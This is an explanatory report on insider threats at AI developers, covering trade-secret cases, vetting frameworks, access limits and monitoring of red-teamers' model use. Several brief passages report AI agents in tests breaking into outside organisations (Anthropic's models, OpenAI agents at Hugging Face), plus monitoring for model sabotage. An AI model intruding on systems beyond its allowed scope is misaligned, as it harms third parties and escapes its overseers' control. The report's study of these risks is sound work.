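Linwei Ding's case has gone further through the courts. Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the supercomputers Google uses to train AI models. From 21 May 2022 until May 2023, he uploaded confidential files to his personal account on Google's cloud service, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The files described Google's specialised AI chips, the network hardware that connects them and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine.

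Published counts of what the former Google engineer took vary. The first indictment listed more than 500 files, and a later one listed more than 1,000. At trial, prosecutors presented evidence on more than 2,000 pages. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026), citing Reuters, put the total at about 14,000 pages, of which 105 contained trade secrets. By those last figures, over 99 percent of the pages were confidential but contained no trade secrets.

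Within weeks of his first upload, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young Chinese company, and by the end of 2022 he was joining its meetings with investors. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, to build systems for training large AI models. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, one of Zhisuan's documents said that it needed only to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform. Ding did not tell Google about either company. Prosecutors said that an intern used Ding's badge while Ding was in China, so that he seemed to be at the office.

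In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer. He had kept his job and access for about 19 months since the first upload.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. The Justice Department called it the first US conviction for economic espionage involving AI. The defence had argued that large numbers of Google's employees and contractors could open many of the documents, and that nobody had shown that Ding had sold or used them commercially.

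On 20 August, seven months after the verdict, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He ruled that the evidence could not prove that Ding knew or intended, during the copying, that the Chinese government would benefit. The dates help explain the ruling. During the copying, the clearest Chinese connection was to a private start-up. The Zhisuan document, which referred to adapting the platform to China's national conditions, dates from November 2023, months after the uploads ended, and Ding applied to a Chinese government talent programme later that year.

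The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day short of a year in prison and two years of supervised release. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement. The standard range was zero to six months, which Chhabria considered too light for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort". Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*.

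Peter Williams, the Trenchant manager, received a sentence more than seven times as long for two counts of the same kind of crime. This is probably partly because the court recognised more harm in his case, since he owes far more in restitution. Prosecutors could also prove sales to a buyer.

Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the State Department sanctioned the five Chinese entities in his business network. The sanctions do not restore the espionage verdict, and accounts that still describe Ding as a convicted economic spy are out of date.

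### Files that leave with employees

Employees of AI developers often move between competitors, and their old employers sometimes accuse them of taking files. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made this accusation in a lawsuit against a former engineer who had gone to OpenAI. The claim depends on what the engineer allegedly took, not on the move to a competitor.

The larger dispute of this type is between OpenAI and Apple, and each accuses the other. Apple sued in July 2026 after hundreds of its employees had moved to OpenAI, and by 30 November it had listed 481 trade secrets that it says OpenAI stole, according to Mekelburg in *Apple alleges OpenAI stole 481 trade secrets, flags hardware chief's role*. Apple says Tang Tan, now OpenAI's chief hardware officer, moved tens of thousands of confidential files and his whole work email account to a personal computer. OpenAI denies the allegations and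 says it has no need for Apple's secrets, but it has agreed not to use any on the list while the case continues.

OpenAI countersued Apple on 27 November. It says that a man who left Apple for OpenAI and returned six months later had sent dozens of documents about prototypes to his personal phone numbers. According to WAM's *OpenAI accuses Apple of stealing trade secrets, obstructing suppliers* (2026), he allegedly presented OpenAI's projects to Apple executives in July at Apple's request.

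These are claims in lawsuits, and both companies have commercial reasons to make them sound serious. The figure of 481 is Apple's own count, so it is a poor measure of how much anyone stole. A dispute over a departing red-teamer might become public in the same way. If a tester took a record of successful jailbreaks to a competitor, the former employer could sue over confidential files, and the court papers might not mention red-teaming prominently.

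### No known case of a red-teamer turning to crime

| Case | What the person took or allegedly took | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alfozan, OpenAI | Executives' conversations; a photograph of a deal document | One charge, which he denies; trial due in January 2027 |
| Ding, Google | Files on AI chips and data centres | Convicted of trade-secret theft; appealing |
| Former xAI engineer | Confidential files | Civil claim by xAI |
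| Former OpenAI employee who returned to Apple | Documents about prototypes | Civil claim by OpenAI |

As far as public accounts show, none of the four was a red-teamer, a safeguards researcher or a contracted evaluator. Nobody has accused them of using offensive skills or knowledge of safeguards to commit crimes, and no publicised case of that kind is known. The closest episode is the unauthorised use of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor, but that episode concerned access to a model. This finding covers cases that reached the national or international press by the start of December 2026. It is not based on a dedicated search of court dockets or news archives for accused red-teamers, so a less prominent case may exist.

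Even a thorough search that found nothing would be weak evidence that red-teamers are safe, because few people have held these jobs for long. Developers do not publish the number, so suppose, for illustration, that 500 people had each spent two years in such a role, with a one-in-1,000 chance of defecting each year. We would expect one case, but there would be a 37 percent chance of none. If only half of all defections became public, the chance of seeing none would rise to 61 percent. With a yearly risk of one in 10,000 and every case public, the chance of seeing none would be 90 percent. Finding no cases would therefore be unsurprising at either rate, but it would be evidence against a much higher one. A yearly risk of one in 100 would produce about ten cases, and it is very unlikely that all ten would stay hidden.

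Those calculations also depend on defections being discovered immediately, and Williams's was not. If a tester had begun selling what he knew about Astra's safeguards on the day it was released in September 2026, there would have been only three months to catch him.

AI developers also have their own reason to settle such matters quietly. OpenAI and Anthropic may each seek a valuation of more than $1 trillion when they go public, and a trial over stolen knowledge of safeguards would reveal a weakness to investors and attackers. OpenAI spoke publicly about the recorder, but by then the FBI had made an arrest, and the company could say that its weights and code appeared untouched.

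It might also be hard to tell that a red-teamer was behind a crime. A red-teamer could sell a jailbreak anonymously without taking a file or using a company account, and the developer may assume that an outsider discovered it. If police catch the seller, the charge may be ordinary computer fraud, and news reports may describe the defendant only as a software engineer.

Some security professionals take known cases as a sign that there are more undetected ones. After Alfozan's arrest, Randy Watt, who runs a firm that sells threat assessments, told reporters that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there". Others may remain hidden, but one arrest isn't enough to estimate how many, and Watt's business benefits when companies believe his figure.

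## How are people screened before they get access?

To screen an applicant, an employer gathers facts about them, compares those facts with the applicant's own account, and then grants full access, partial access or none. The steps below come mainly from American and British government practice and from proposals to adapt it for AI developers.

### What each check can find

Screening starts by confirming that applicants are who they claim to be and may work in the country. Britain's basic government check covers identity, the right to work, employment history and criminal record, according to Government Digital and Data's *The vetting process*. An identity check can expose someone who applies under a stolen name, and it ensures that later checks search the right person's records. But it doesn't reveal what applicants intend to do, and Trenchant knew Peter Williams's real identity even though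 he gave the Russian broker a false name.

Employers that check criminal records have to decide how much each conviction matters. IANA, which coordinates the internet's domain name system, publishes a list of convictions that disqualify people from looking after the system's most important cryptographic keys. Its *KSK Personnel Security Policy* disqualifies people for five years for perjury and for life for a computer crime. An AI developer that copied this rule would turn away someone convicted of hacking at 19 who had since spent 20 years in lawful security work. A criminal record check also misses every offence that never reached a court. Joshua Schulte collected illegal images while he worked for the CIA, but there was no conviction for the agency to find.

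Former employers can confirm dates and job titles, and they sometimes explain why a person left. Their answers catch invented experience but also repeat their mistakes. In the spring of 2025, Trenchant's files would have shown a recently promoted general manager and a developer fired on suspicion of theft. An employer who relied on those files would have rejected the developer, who may have done nothing wrong, and hired the general manager, who was the thief.

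People who have worked with an applicant can describe things that aren't in the files, such as how they handle secrets or respond to a reprimand. For example, Schulte's colleagues and managers knew about his quarrel. But applicants usually name people who will praise them, so a careful investigator also interviews others. Former intelligence officers are harder to check this way because their colleagues may not be free to discuss their work.

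Financial records show debts, missed payments and bankruptcies, which might tempt a person to sell secrets. They're much less useful for finding unexplained wealth in someone as well paid as Williams. An employer can ask applicants to list all their accounts and assets. A dishonest applicant may leave some out, but an employer who discovers the omission has a reason to withdraw access without having to prove a theft.

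Outside interests include second jobs, directorships and investments. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and began discussing a job at a Chinese company in 2022, so no check at hiring could have found that conflict of interest. If Google had asked him about outside work again in 2023, he would have had to disclose his work with two companies or lie about it.

Foreign ties are hard to judge because many innocent people have them. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an article in the American law and national security journal Just Security, cites an estimate that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. The article points to a test in US arms-export rules that is based more on conduct than on nationality. It covers "substantive contacts" with certain countries, including regular travel there, continuing contact with their agents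 or citizens, and business or financial ties. The test would have picked up Abdulrahman Alfozan's position at an investment firm in Riyadh, though that is weak evidence of anything. It might have found nothing on Williams, who seems to have chosen his Russian buyer for the price.

An interview lets an investigator ask about gaps and contradictions in the paperwork, and about anything the records don't cover. But an interviewer without evidence can do little against a confident liar. Williams confessed only at his second FBI interview, after agents showed him his contracts and receipts.

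Someone then has to decide whether to grant access. Fixed rules such as IANA's are easy to explain and treat applicants alike, but they don't cover anything that isn't on the list. A reviewer using individual judgement can consider an old offence or an unusual family history, but two reviewers may reach different decisions about the same person. Access can also be granted in stages. An employer might let a new evaluator read test results while the checks continue, and give her access to the model itself only when they are complete.

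Some mistakes are inevitable, because a search may turn up a debt the applicant has already repaid or the conviction of someone with the same name. Britain has a panel for appeals against government vetting decisions, and the Cabinet Office's *Security Vetting Appeals Panel Framework Document* (2024) sets out its responsibilities. Private employers may have no similar panel.

Appeals work badly when the reason for a refusal is secret. Just Security reports that Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told a US Senate committee that employers should not share a counterintelligence assessment with the candidate. His concern is reasonable, since a real spy would learn what had given him away. But an innocent candidate who never sees the assessment cannot correct mistakes in it, such as being confused with someone else.

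### How governments decide whom to check most closely

Putting everyone through all these steps would be slow and intrusive, so governments first grade each post by how much harm its holder could do, then use the grade to decide how thorough the checks should be.

In the United States, a national security post has one of three grades: Noncritical-Sensitive, Critical-Sensitive or Special-Sensitive. Even the lowest grade covers posts whose holders could cause "significant or serious damage" to national security, according to eCFR's *Sensitivity level designations and investigative requirements*, the online text of the federal rule. OPM's *Position Designation System* (2017), a guide from the federal personnel office, bases the grade on access to classified information and on any other duties that would let the holder do such damage. The same reasoning can apply to an AI developer that holds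 no classified information, because a person who can copy its model weights could do great harm.

The grade determines how much investigators look into. To decide whether a particular person should have a clearance, American officials apply Security Executive Agent Directive 4, known as SEAD-4, which has 13 guidelines:

- allegiance to the United States;
- foreign influence, such as relatives whom another government could threaten;
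- foreign preference, meaning conduct that favours another country;
- sexual behaviour;
- personal conduct, including dishonesty during the vetting itself;
- finances;
- alcohol;
- drugs;
- psychological conditions;
- criminal conduct;
- handling of protected information;
- outside activities;
- use of information technology.

Each guideline describes what raises a concern and what can reduce it. For example, a large debt counts against an applicant, but less so if it came from a medical emergency and she is repaying it. Officials weigh everything they know about the applicant together and refuse the applicant if they are still in doubt.

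The guideline on information technology covers whether a person respects the limits on a computer system. That is what an employer most needs to know about someone it pays to break into computer systems, so the guideline is especially relevant to people with offensive-security knowledge. Schulte's misuse of his administrator powers, for example, gave the CIA a reason to re-examine his clearance as well as his permissions.

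American officials now rely largely on continuous vetting, and the Defense Department had moved about four million employees and contractors to it by late 2021, according to Federal News Network's *‘Still work to be done’ on security clearance reform efforts*. In April 2026 the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which vets staff at defence contractors, announced an end to periodic reinvestigations of those staff. Under DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026), staff at every clearance level must still submit a new questionnaire every five years, which is a long gap between questions about outside work and foreign contacts.

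Britain similarly has several levels of vetting. United Kingdom Security Vetting (2020), the government's vetting service, lists five main ones: the Accreditation Check, the Counter Terrorist Check, Level 1B, the Security Check and Developed Vetting. The department responsible for a post decides which level it requires. According to the government's guidance, *National security vetting*, a basic check of identity, work history and criminal record comes before the upper four levels but is not itself a clearance.

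The UK government's *IPSA Policy* (2021) lets accredited private contractors sponsor their own employees for vetting. Other contractors can usually get their staff vetted through the public body that hired the company. Both routes are for government contracts, so they would not automatically cover a red-teamer who tests a commercial model.

### RAND's security levels and the SL5 Standard

How thoroughly an AI developer should screen its staff depends on whom it is trying to keep out. A check that deters a petty criminal may do little against an intelligence agency that can spend years preparing a recruit.

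RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, made this idea the basis of a 2024 report on protecting model weights. Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-authored the report, summarises it in *Securing AI Model Weights*. According to that summary, the report sorts attackers by ability, from opportunistic criminals to the best-funded state operations, and identifies 38 ways to attack. It then defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, with a set of defences that should roughly achieve each one.

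RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the framework from weights to the techniques and know-how behind AI models, and again defines five levels. A formal programme against insider threats first appears at the third level, and the top two require "government-standard personnel vetting", which companies might not be able to achieve without government help. The experts consulted for the report thought that even the least capable attackers could readily exploit human weaknesses. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also observe that know-how can leak through ordinary conversation, while a company can at least keep its weights on secured servers. What a red-teamer knows about a model's filters can leak in the same way.

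The most detailed plan for screening staff at AI developers comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from leading developers. It wants companies to be able to reach the highest of RAND's five security levels by 2028 or 2029. In May 2026, the group published a preliminary draft, dated March, of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). RAND's levels describe the defences of a whole organisation, but the draft also sorts individual posts into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to their access to the models that need the most protection and to the infrastructure that protects them. Employers would review each post every year and whenever its duties changed significantly.

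| Level | Screening | What the person agrees to |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A detailed background questionnaire | Standard confidentiality terms and monitoring |
| SenL-3 | The same questionnaire | Also reporting foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | The questionnaire, plus interviews with the person and references | Also giving notice of travel and needing a second person's approval for critical operations |
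| SenL-5 | As for SenL-4 | Also special rules for people who look after model weights, and restrictions after they leave |

The questionnaire is a "Private SF-86", modelled on Standard Form 86, the long form that applicants for American security clearances have traditionally filled in. A company would check the answers against sources that private employers may lawfully use. It would screen people again every 18 months at SenL-1, falling to every 13 months at SenL-5. It would screen them sooner if they moved to a more sensitive post or if monitoring produced a warning.

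Those intervals are much shorter than the US government's five years between questionnaires. Frequent questions can partly make up for the government records a company cannot see. Ding kept his job and access for about 19 months after his first upload, so even on the 18-month schedule he would have been questioned again at least once. Schulte copied the CIA's archive within weeks of his transfer to another branch, so only a check prompted by the transfer or by his misuse of administrator powers could have come soon enough.

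Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a company can vet people well enough by itself. They call private vetting "inherently limited" and list its adequacy first among their open questions. They are concerned with state operations that have budgets of up to $1 billion and years to prepare. Such an operation could recruit someone with an honest past, or invent a past that passes an ordinary background check. The draft also leaves open how to screen non-American staff to an equivalent standard.

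Later wording in the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* sets out two screening routes. In a formal partnership, government investigators would examine the person and officials would make the decision. The task force expects this route to give the strongest assurance, but it needs a willing government and perhaps new legal powers. The private route uses the five sensitivity levels. Companies could adopt it without waiting for anyone else, though information from the government would improve it greatly.

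The draft grades posts mainly by access, which creates a more specific problem for red-teamers. Its list of assets to protect includes models, their inputs and outputs, and research, but it does not mention records of working jailbreaks or knowledge of how safeguards fail. An employer that adopted the scheme would have to decide how to grade a tester who never works with the weights but knows the filters better than almost anyone.

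### What AI developers say about their own screening

Developers have said more about how they try to catch insider threats than about how they choose staff. In 2024 OpenAI advertised for an investigator to "detect, analyze, and mitigate potential insider threats", according to MSPoweruser's *OpenAI now hires investigators to crack down on leakers from inside*. The investigator would work with the legal and personnel departments and help staff learn about security. By late 2026 the company was also advertising for a senior global security investigator with counter-intelligence skills, The Straits Times reported. When seeking cyber red-teamers, Anthropic asked for "discretion and integrity" but did not explain how it tests for those qualities.

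Both companies have also recruited former intelligence officials. OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, on its board in 2024, and Anthropic added David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, to its national security advisory council. Both men know how government vetting works, but their appointments do not show that either company has copied it.

City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* relays 2025 reports that OpenAI used fingerprint scanners and allowed only staff formally "read in" to some projects to discuss them. If later complaints about wide access to the company's code are right, these restrictions did not cover every project. An unnamed source told NDTV that in August 2026 OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to improving its security infrastructure.

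None of these accounts establishes which checks a red-teamer must pass before first using a model without safeguards. The SL5 draft can't establish this either, because it is a proposal. Its acknowledgments include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, with a note that the people named do not necessarily endorse everything in the draft.

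### What Memorandum 11 offers

The American government may help AI developers vet their staff. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which mainly concerns how the armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI. It also gave the secretaries of war and energy, the director of national intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI. These partnerships "may include" shared threat intelligence, joint red-teaming exercises and "assisting with personnel vetting".

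The memorandum does not explain what that assistance would be. Officials might advise companies on what to ask, compare names with intelligence records, or investigate people and grant them clearances. Just Security favours having the government keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation about access. Companies would benefit from records they could never see, and the arrangement might ease conflicts with state laws on background reports. But the company would have to act on a recommendation without knowing the reasons for it, and a mistaken refusal would be hard to correct.

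It is unclear whether any company has received help with vetting. The 120-day deadline passed on 3 October 2026, but agencies could have met it by sharing only threat intelligence. The memorandum gives companies no right to assistance, and the work depends on available funds. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a larger national programme in which personnel security would be one of several parts.

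### Three jobs at one company

Suppose an AI developer is about to give three new employees access to its models. Leah will build features for customers, using the same public model the customers use. Tom will test how well an unreleased model without safeguards can break into computers. Ines will maintain the servers that hold the model weights and will be able to copy them.

Just Security proposes three levels of screening that roughly match these jobs, although its main concern is foreign employees and export law. Most staff would only have their legal status checked and their names searched on government lists of restricted people. Those who use unreleased models or run cyber evaluations would also have their foreign contacts reviewed. The few who can move model weights or switch off safeguards would go through something close to SEAD-4, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting.

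Applied to everyone, whatever their nationality, and combined with the ordinary checks, a proportionate scheme might look like this:

| Check | Leah: public model | Tom: model without safeguards | Ines: can copy weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity, right to work and restricted lists | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Employment history and criminal record, where lawful | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| References | Confirm past jobs | Interview people who supervised his security work | Interview several people, including some she did not name |
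| Outside interests and foreign contacts | Declare conflicting work | Full declaration and review | Full declaration and review |
| Finances | No | Ask about serious debts and conflicts of interest | Detailed disclosure |
| Personal interview | Ordinary job interview | Yes, on how he has handled vulnerabilities | Yes, covering her whole history |
| Repeat checks | When her job changes | At set intervals and after warning signs | Every 13 months, with continuous vetting in between |
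| Government check | No | If available and the model is dangerous enough | Yes, if available |

Lighter screening for Leah makes sense only if the public model is all she can access. If she can also read the company's code, including how its safeguards work, the employer should either screen her more thoroughly or, more simply, block her access to those files.

Tom is the hardest to grade. He could do serious harm without stealing anything, by using the model to attack a real target. But the employer can restrict where the model runs and review what he asks it to do. If he can also switch off the safeguards for other people, his post belongs in the same grade as Ines's. She needs the closest checks even if she knows little about hacking, because the company could never recover a stolen copy of the weights.

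Thiergart and colleagues' draft requires the long questionnaire even at SenL-1, so Leah would face more screening than under this table. If the company had 3,000 people in posts like hers and 20 in posts like Ines's, screening Leah's group every 18 months would mean 2,000 cases a year, compared with about 18 for Ines's group at 13-month intervals. The security team would spend most of its time on the people who could do the least damage. A developer that expects a foreign state to plant a junior employee and wait for her promotion might accept that workload. Most others would do better to investigate Ines thoroughly and, if Leah applies to join Tom's team, to screen her again before she first opens the unprotected model.

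## How are trained staff supervised while they have access?

After someone passes screening, the employer has to decide how much they can access and how closely to record what they do. Suppose Tom, the evaluator in the previous example, has six weeks to measure how well an unreleased model without safeguards finds flaws in one web browser. His employer can't stop him learning from the work, but it can limit what else he can access and check what he asks the model to do. Most of the evidence on how AI developers supervise people like Tom comes from the companies' own statements and reporting on OpenAI. Many of the methods come from government security standards and older technology firms.

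### Limits on what one person can reach

The usual starting point is "least privilege", which means giving each user only the access their duties require. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, includes it among the principles in its *Issue Brief*. For Tom, it would mean access to one model, in one test environment, for six weeks. The access should then end automatically, because people seldom ask to have their access removed. Anthropic described a similar design in an older post on securing frontier models, in which nobody has permanent access to critical systems. An employee who needs access asks a coworker for it for a limited period and gives a business reason.

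Separate workspaces limit the damage if a staff member turns against the developer. Tom's would let him use the model and a test copy of the browser, but would not contain the model's weights or the internal description of the filters. Anyone who stole his account would face the same limits. The CIA unit that employed Joshua Schulte did not separate its hacking tools in this way.

For the most dangerous actions, such as copying weights, many security standards require two people to approve. Thiergart and colleagues would require at least one of them to hold the highest of the SL5 draft's five sensitivity levels. If one employee in 1,000 were dishonest and the system picked the approver at random, the chance that both were dishonest would be about one in a million. But accomplices choose each other, and two of the BlackCat attackers, who were both negotiators at DigitalMint, could have approved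 each other's requests. The SL5 draft repeats advice from NIST, the US standards agency, to consider rotating approvers for this reason. The second person must also feel free to refuse, which is hard when the request comes from a general manager like Peter Williams.

Restricting outbound connections makes it harder to send stolen material outside the company. Anthropic lists limits on outbound bandwidth among its "ASL-3" protections, a set of measures for its more dangerous models. These limits work well for model weights because the files are large. At 20 megabits per second, two terabytes of weights would take more than nine days to send, long enough for someone to notice. An exploit of 100 kilobytes would take a fraction of a second, so a company also needs to control where data can go, though neither control affects what Tom remembers.

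When Tom changes jobs, his old access should end the same day, and someone should check for permissions missing from the records, like the access Schulte kept. OpenAI now uses AI models to search its systems for excessive permissions and unintended connections, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026).

### Why logging files is not enough

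Conventional monitoring records who opens, copies or sends a file. It suits cases like that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, because the secrets he took were already in files. But a model without safeguards can produce new secrets. If Tom asks it for a working exploit against a bank's software, he gets sensitive material without opening a protected file. The file log would show only that he had used the model, as his job requires.

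In 2026, a few contractors at data-labelling companies obtained a key to Anthropic's models and used them outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The access lasted several weeks, and for about two of them it included Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Nobody took weights or customer data, so monitoring only for stolen files would not have detected the misuse. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

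An employer therefore needs to record people's requests to a model and its responses, along with the account, the model version and the task. Reviewers have to compare Tom's requests with his assignment, because a search for alarming requests would return almost everything he types. He might try to break the browser forty times in a normal morning, but even one request about a hospital's network needs an explanation.

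Records of what trained staff do with a model are of little use unless someone reviews them promptly. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. It had missed the incidents for about three months, until staff reviewed the transcripts. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress put the review at 141,006 test runs and asked whether Anthropic could affirm that there were no other incidents. The models in those tests were acting on their own, but the same delay could occur with records of what staff ask a model to do.

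Companies are turning to AI to review large volumes of monitoring records. Help Net Security reported that AI systems at OpenAI sort almost all initial security alerts before a human analyst sees them, and that people still make the high-impact decisions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists automatic monitoring of how staff use Claude Code, its programming tool. This monitoring is meant to catch sabotage by the model, but its records can also reveal sabotage by an employee. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026) sets a broader goal of "eyes on everything" by 1 January 2027. The company wants to keep central records of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by "insiders (both human and AI)".

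These logs are also a new target for theft. A full record of Tom's six weeks would contain every exploit the model wrote and every request that got past a filter. Someone outside his team should hold it, and the system should record each time anyone reads it. At Trenchant, Williams had the most to hide, and he could read the logs himself and see what the company knew.

### Espionage briefings and duties to report

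Some warning signs don't appear in logs, so an employer can ask staff to report foreign contacts, outside jobs and attempts to recruit them, and teach them how to recognize a recruitment attempt.

OpenAI uses stories to warn staff about spies, according to Mint. In one, a spy with a child befriends an employee who is at a playground with their own child, and gradually asks about work. In another, foreign agents send a woman with champagne to an American diplomat's hotel room in Russia, then another woman, then a young man. The company also tells staff not to wear its logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on public transport, and to wipe whiteboards in case kitchen or cleaning staff are compromised. It repeats these reminders on its internal Slack.

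Briefings like these help honest employees notice an approach early, before they have done anything wrong. They would have done little to stop Williams, who approached the Russian broker himself. The stories also concern outsiders seeking secrets, and employees may find it much harder to report a friend at work. The Frontier Model Forum recommends insider-threat training partly to make colleagues more accountable to one another.

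A duty to report works only if staff can report safely. If Tom mentions that a former classmate has offered him paid advisory work abroad, and the company immediately removes him from his project, his colleagues will learn to keep such offers to themselves. The company would do better to thank him, ask a few questions and tell him whether he may accept. It could still restrict his access if the offer created a real conflict of interest, but it should explain why.

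### From an alert to a fair inquiry

An insider-risk team considers facts from different parts of an organization together and decides whether they require action. A security engineer may know that someone changed his own permissions, while a personnel officer knows that he is furious with his manager, and neither fact means much alone. Schulte's managers at the CIA knew both of these things about him and still failed to prevent the theft.

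Thiergart and colleagues propose that the team coordinate information security, personnel security, legal advice, human resources and physical security. In its accompanying text, NIST cites "compelling evidence" that continuing resentment and conflicts with colleagues often precede some kinds of insider crime. That is a sensible reason to look more closely at someone who has already triggered an alert, but not to suspect everyone who has quarrelled with a manager. NIST also warns that using personnel records raises serious privacy concerns, and makes lawyers responsible for keeping the monitoring legal.

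OpenAI's job advertisements suggest that it has a team of this kind. *Insider Risk Investigator* describes someone who analyses suspicious activity, works with the legal and personnel departments, runs awareness training and oversees controls against data loss. An earlier version of the advertisement calls the post part of OpenAI's "commitment to the White House", presumably the voluntary promises that AI companies made in 2023. *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* offers $266,000 to $385,000 for building the detection systems. An advertisement for another investigator, who would protect OpenAI's secret hardware projects, lists door records, visitor logs, device logs, public information and communications metadata (such as who contacted whom and when).

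None of the advertisements covers what happens to an employee who comes under suspicion. The Trenchant case suggests what a fair process would need. Suppose the monitoring system flags Tom for 40 requests about a payment system outside his assignment.

An analyst would first ask the person who set the task whether it had changed. If a manager had widened the test in a message and nobody had updated the record, Tom would have done nothing wrong, and the analyst would correct the record and close the alert.

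If there is no such explanation, the team preserves the logs and suspends Tom's access to the unprotected model, but keeps him on full pay and lets him do other work. This limits the possible harm without treating him as guilty, and gives the team time to investigate. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job* cites a 2026 Ponemon Institute figure that organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident. That average covers many kinds of company, and an AI developer with better records might be faster.

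The investigator should be someone outside Tom's chain of command who could not have made the requests. Trenchant made the mistake of letting Williams oversee the inquiry into his own thefts. The investigator should also test other explanations, including that someone else used Tom's account. An independent investigator could have checked whether the developer Trenchant fired even had access to the Chrome exploits.

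Tom should then see the specific requests and have a chance to answer. The company might delay this step if he could destroy evidence or if the police asked it to wait, but should not skip it. Someone other than the investigator should make the decision and write down the reasons. If Tom is cleared, he should get his access back, and the alert should not count against him at his next screening.

### Help with debt, distress and disputes

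Supervision can also include support for staff before anyone has done anything wrong. An employer might offer confidential counselling and debt advice, a manager outside the team to settle disputes, and time away from sensitive work with a guaranteed return to it.

These services cost much less than a stolen exploit, and most people who use them will never have considered stealing. But the evidence that they prevent theft is weak. Williams told the court about burnout and money troubles, but he was very well paid and had ignored his wife's suggestions to step back, so counselling or debt advice might not have changed anything. Schulte's managers responded to his dispute by moving him, and the move became part of his grievance.

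OpenAI's advertisement for a security engineer lists mental health and wellness support among its general benefits, but a red-teamer might still worry that using it would put their access at risk. An employer can reduce that worry by keeping counselling records from the insider-risk team unless there is a serious danger. It could also promise that debt or depression alone won't end anyone's access.

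Staff need somewhere to take disputes about the company's own conduct. In March 2026 Anthropic published an updated policy on reporting breaches of its safety rules and protecting those who report them. The update added more reporting channels and an informal way to raise questions, according to Anthropic (2026). A policy like this can give an employee with a real safety complaint an alternative to taking files. It also helps the insider-risk team, which might otherwise mistake a whistleblower for someone stealing files.

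### OpenAI's internal security record

Supervision can be uneven within one company, as it is at OpenAI. In July 2025 journalists reported strict new controls there, including fingerprint scanners and "information tenting", which limits how many employees can see sensitive work and where they may discuss it. Wilkins's *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, which relays the Financial Times, reports that the company's computers also blocked outside connections by default and that staff needed approval for each exception.

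In November 2026, soon after OpenAI found the hidden recorder in its conference room, Reuters published a report on the company's security, which The Indian Express carried. Five people familiar with the matter said that staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 and had taken them to senior leaders and the board. Some staff came away believing that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security, they said. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" and shared it with some board members after an outsider had broken in and taken details about GPT-4. OpenAI said the intruder had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company.

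The complaints covered the shared code store, which let staff read about one another's projects, and the research documentation that OpenAI kept on Slack and GitHub. The shared store was large and confusing, which may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it quickly. Three people also said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools, including the isolated environments in which researchers test new models. Employees often modified those tools, sometimes without anyone checking the changes. This matters especially for red-teamers, because the test environment is supposed to contain the attacks they run.

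Two employees warned by email that OpenAI was not monitoring its most advanced models closely enough during testing, according to the Greek news site Enikos, citing The New York Times. The employees said managers replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to meet the release schedule. Some months later, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

OpenAI spokesperson Elana Widmann told Reuters that the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. "The actions we've taken recently show that program doing its job," she said. OpenAI added that it now regularly reviews its internal tools and restricts access to sensitive work. It also said its approach has been strong under Dane Stuckey, who became its chief information security officer in October 2024.

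The complaints come from unnamed people, and employees have more reason to talk to reporters if their warnings came true. But OpenAI's reply mostly describes its current controls and does not show that managers acted on the earlier warnings. In August 2026, the company also decided to move a quarter of its production engineers to security, which suggests that it saw serious gaps.

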